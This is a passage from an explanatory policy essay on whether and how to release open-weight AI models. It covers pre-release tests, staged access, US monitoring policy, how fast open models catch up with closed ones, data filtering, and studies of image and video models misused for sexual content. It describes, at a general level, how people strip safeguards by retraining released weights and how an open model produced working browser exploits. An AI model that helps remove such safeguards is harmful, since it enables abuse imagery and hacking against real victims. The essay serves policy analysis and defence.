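Özcan and colleagues want the conditions for release to become stricter as models become more capable. A developer could freely publish a modest model, but to publish a more advanced one, it would need credible evidence that it could manage the risks. Their best argument is that without tests before release, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

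OpenAI tried something similar in July 2025, when it postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. In terms of the example, OpenAI incurred *c* and found no reason to cancel. A sensible policy will usually have this result when *p* is small.

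Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The main practical objection to testing first is that one company's caution prevents little harm if its competitors publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues answer that developers need common standards, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users for approved purposes. That would meet the objection if the leading developers in both the United States and China accepted the standards, but no such agreement exists yet.

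With staged access, a developer can offer a model on its own servers, first to a few testers and then to the public, and publish the weights last. Users get much of the benefit while they wait for the weights, so *c* falls. The developer sees how people try to misuse the model, so *p* rises, and can still switch the model off. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged access is harder for small developers and academics. It may also take a long time, since NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

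### What a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues agree that releasing weights is irreversible but don't think this settles whether to release them. They ask how much risk a release adds to the risk from closed models, web search and other existing tools. In the formula, *L* should include only this additional loss.

Kapoor and colleagues propose that anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should work through six steps: naming the threat and the people likely to carry it out, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, asking how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and stating the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They consider these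 six studies insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, but don't call them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence of successful malicious use. For intimate images made without consent, they judged the added risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model can be trained to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise can then use it. So the added-risk argument, which people often cite in defence of open weights, is a reason not to release image models without safeguards.

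Kapoor and colleagues thought it was infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a laptop or even a phone. They thought a crackdown on models tailored for intimate images was both feasible and warranted. Civitai's ban a year later partly supported their view, because it quickly removed such models from Civitai but not from Hugging Face.

The conclusions of this approach go out of date. The judgement about software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024. According to an October 2026 report by the research organisation Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model had been given security fixes that were published but had not yet reached users. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, so this doesn't refute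 them, but a low estimate from 2024 is a poor reason to now release a model capable of hacking.

A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can have evidence that people misuse a model before it is released. If a developer may publish until someone demonstrates added risk, the first model with a new dangerous ability will be published, and the evidence will come too late to be of much use. If the developer must instead prove that a model adds no risk, it may never be able to publish anything. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, consider the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

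### Benefits persist too

Irreversibility also protects people who use a model for good purposes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments. Scientists with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment years later, whatever the developer does, and the mirrors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 let them do so.

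The formula already allows for this by assuming that all of *B* survives a withdrawal. If anything, that assumption overstates the case for immediate release, because a recall strong enough to stop most abuse would probably also take the model away from most legitimate users, who are more likely to comply. In the example, though, a withdrawal that destroyed 90 per cent of the benefit would raise the flipping point only from about 0.86 to 0.90, since the developer would rarely need to withdraw the model.

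Persistent benefits matter more as a reason to think *B* is large. A university or hospital can build on a model with confidence if nobody can take it away, and can run it without sending confidential data to another company. These are good reasons to publish a model that has passed its tests, but weaker reasons to skip the tests, because these users lose only *c* from a short delay.

### Monitoring and US policy since 2024

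NTIA considered three policies in 2024: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. After receiving 332 public comments, it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It argued that restrictions could slow research into AI safety and drive investment to more permissive countries, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict their own models.

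Under NTIA's plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare a response in case the threshold was crossed. But NTIA admits that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models had been released. It therefore proposes watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. It calls the time until open models catch up the "policymaking runway". The government would have to notice a danger and act on it within that time, but NTIA wrote that it did not yet have the capacity to respond effectively to many of the risks.

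The plan would not have covered most of the withdrawn image models. It deals with models of at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA notes that people make synthetic abuse images with much smaller ones.

President Trump rescinded the executive order behind NTIA's report in January 2025. By mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US rules on releasing weights and growing White House support for American leadership in open models. According to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, after officials had suggested export controls on Chinese open models. He says little is known about the programme,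 so the details may differ.

If his account is right, the government reviews the models that developers can still switch off and exempts those they can't. The difficulty of recalling released weights is a reason to do the opposite, or at least to review both. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI advises core safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues link the code's emphasis on the pre-release stage to the difficulty of monitoring open models afterwards.

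Defenders of the exemption argue that a review would be pointless, because reviewers would test the model with its safeguards while criminals would use a version without them. MacCarthy replies that people can also bypass the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. A better reply may be that reviewers can also test the model without its safeguards.

MacCarthy would also ban open models that fail, and he thinks the ban could work because it would apply to hosts and cloud companies. GitHub removed hundreds of repositories after Meta complained about LLaMA, which supports his point about hosts. But he goes too far when he writes that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's servers, since LLaMA spread by torrent. His argument is stronger for models too large to run at home.

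### How soon open models catch up

NTIA's runway, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, is now short. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly from an estimated three months or so in October 2025. For hacking ability, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

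Others dispute how to measure the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects reports a range of three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek released its R1 model. It also objects that Epoch tests models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Under any of these estimates, a government would have less than a year before open models caught up.

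A short lag before someone else publishes an equivalent model strengthens a developer's case for immediate release only if it reduces the harm from release more than the benefit. If the lag is four months, withholding the model prevents only four months of harm, but releasing it also gives people only four months of extra benefit. If *L*, *B* and *c* all shrink in the same proportion, the result of the inequality doesn't change.

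Withholding a model's weights brings less benefit if a comparable open model soon follows, but for some hazards even a few months' delay can be valuable to defenders. A software company that learns of a model's hacking ability four months early can use that time to repair the flaws the model would have found. The length of the delay also depends on what developers decide. A handful of companies publish the strongest open models, and if most of them waited for tests before release, the delay would grow.

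### Filtering, tamper resistance and audits

Since withdrawing a model recovers so little, a developer's best chance to prevent harm is before release. The UK AI Security Institute rates filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model among the most important measures available, though it describes its ratings as its researchers' best guesses.

Filtering means removing material on a harmful subject before training, so that the model never learns it. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering a language model's data was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, and it did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. The result is encouraging, although the institute is reporting on its own work. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering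 method that took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to work out why some filters fail. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes an entire field of science, but not when it removes examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again.

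Safeguards added after training have a worse record. Developers can train a model to suppress a harmful ability and to resist attempts to restore it, but the UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current methods in minutes. Research on image models is somewhat more encouraging. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones.

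Casper and colleagues think such safeguards can at most make harmful retraining sufficiently laborious. That would deter casual users, but once one skilled person retrains a model and uploads it, others can use it without repeating the work. The altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 spread this way. Resistance to retraining therefore protects people much better when hosts also remove retrained models, but the experience with Hugging Face on removal is discouraging.

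In a full-access audit, the auditor has the weights and can modify the model as a criminal might before testing it. This shows the developer how harmful the model could become, whereas an auditor who can only send requests learns how the published version behaves. The audit raises *p*, the chance of finding a hazard while the developer can still cancel the release, but it doesn't make the model itself safer.

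Auditing a model before release helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against models already available, and Özcan and colleagues object that this standard keeps moving and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Each new release raises the level of danger that the standard permits in the next one. An auditor also has limited time and money, while users can experiment with the weights for years.

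### Did developers' choices change which models people misused?

The Kamachee study, first published in December 2025, tries to answer this for video generators. The researchers chose ten families of open-weight models that each had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the previous month. They counted how often each family appeared in ordinary and in sexual sections of Reddit, among the models on Civitai and a related archive, and among the videos on Civitai. They then divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means people used the family disproportionately for sexual content.

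| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No figure |

Kamachee and colleagues say the first four families are disproportionately used for sexual content. That is convincing only for Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Wan exceeds 1 on all three measures, while the other three families each exceed 1 on only one.

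The researchers checked what each of the ten developers had reported doing before release. None mentioned staged access, tests of a retrained model or safeguards against retraining. Five had licences that prohibited making intimate images without consent. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one short reply.

With so little information, the study can't show that safeguards affected how people used the video models. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered sexual material from Wan's training data, yet Wan became the most popular model for sexual videos. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, and hardly anyone used Mochi 1 for such videos. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or people may have preferred Wan because its videos looked better. The study's subtitle says that company choices "predictably shape misuse patterns", but its authors acknowledge that they could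 not directly analyse the link between safeguards and harm. They also used all sexual content as a stand-in for abuse, including fictional scenes and pictures made with consent.

Kamachee and colleagues' comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion is better evidence, because Stability AI said it had filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2. On Civitai, they found 37,075 sexual models built on version 1, 186 built on version 2, and 19,015 built on SDXL, the next generation.

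The fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the filter's specific effect on sexual use, because people built far fewer models of any kind on version 2. For every 100 non-sexual models, there were 49 sexual ones for version 1, 20 for version 2 and 69 for SDXL. By that measure, sexual use fell by about 60 per cent with version 2 and more than recovered with SDXL. But the filter may also be one reason people abandoned version 2, in which case 60 per cent understates the filter's effect. The researchers say that other differences between the versions could also have contributed.

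They infer from SDXL's popularity that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images, though the company doesn't say in its technical report whether it did. Eight months after making a model that was of little use to people who wanted sexual images, Stability AI released SDXL, which suited them very well.

A sceptic could argue that these people would otherwise have stayed with version 1.5 or moved to Flux, so a stricter SDXL would have changed which tool they used but not the number of victims. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that many offenders are teenagers with few skills, whom a small obstacle can stop, and compare the problem to online piracy. In one study they cite, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined users could still find the files. That comparison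 supports making harmful models harder to find, but it is weaker support for filtering a new model while older, unfiltered ones are still easy to get.

Filtering training data has the most effect when no good alternative model exists yet. Stability AI and its partners had that opportunity in August 2022, before anyone could download a comparable model. They trained Stable Diffusion 1 on weakly filtered web images and relied on a licence, a beta test and an optional filter. When version 2 came out three months later, anyone who disliked it could keep using version 1.
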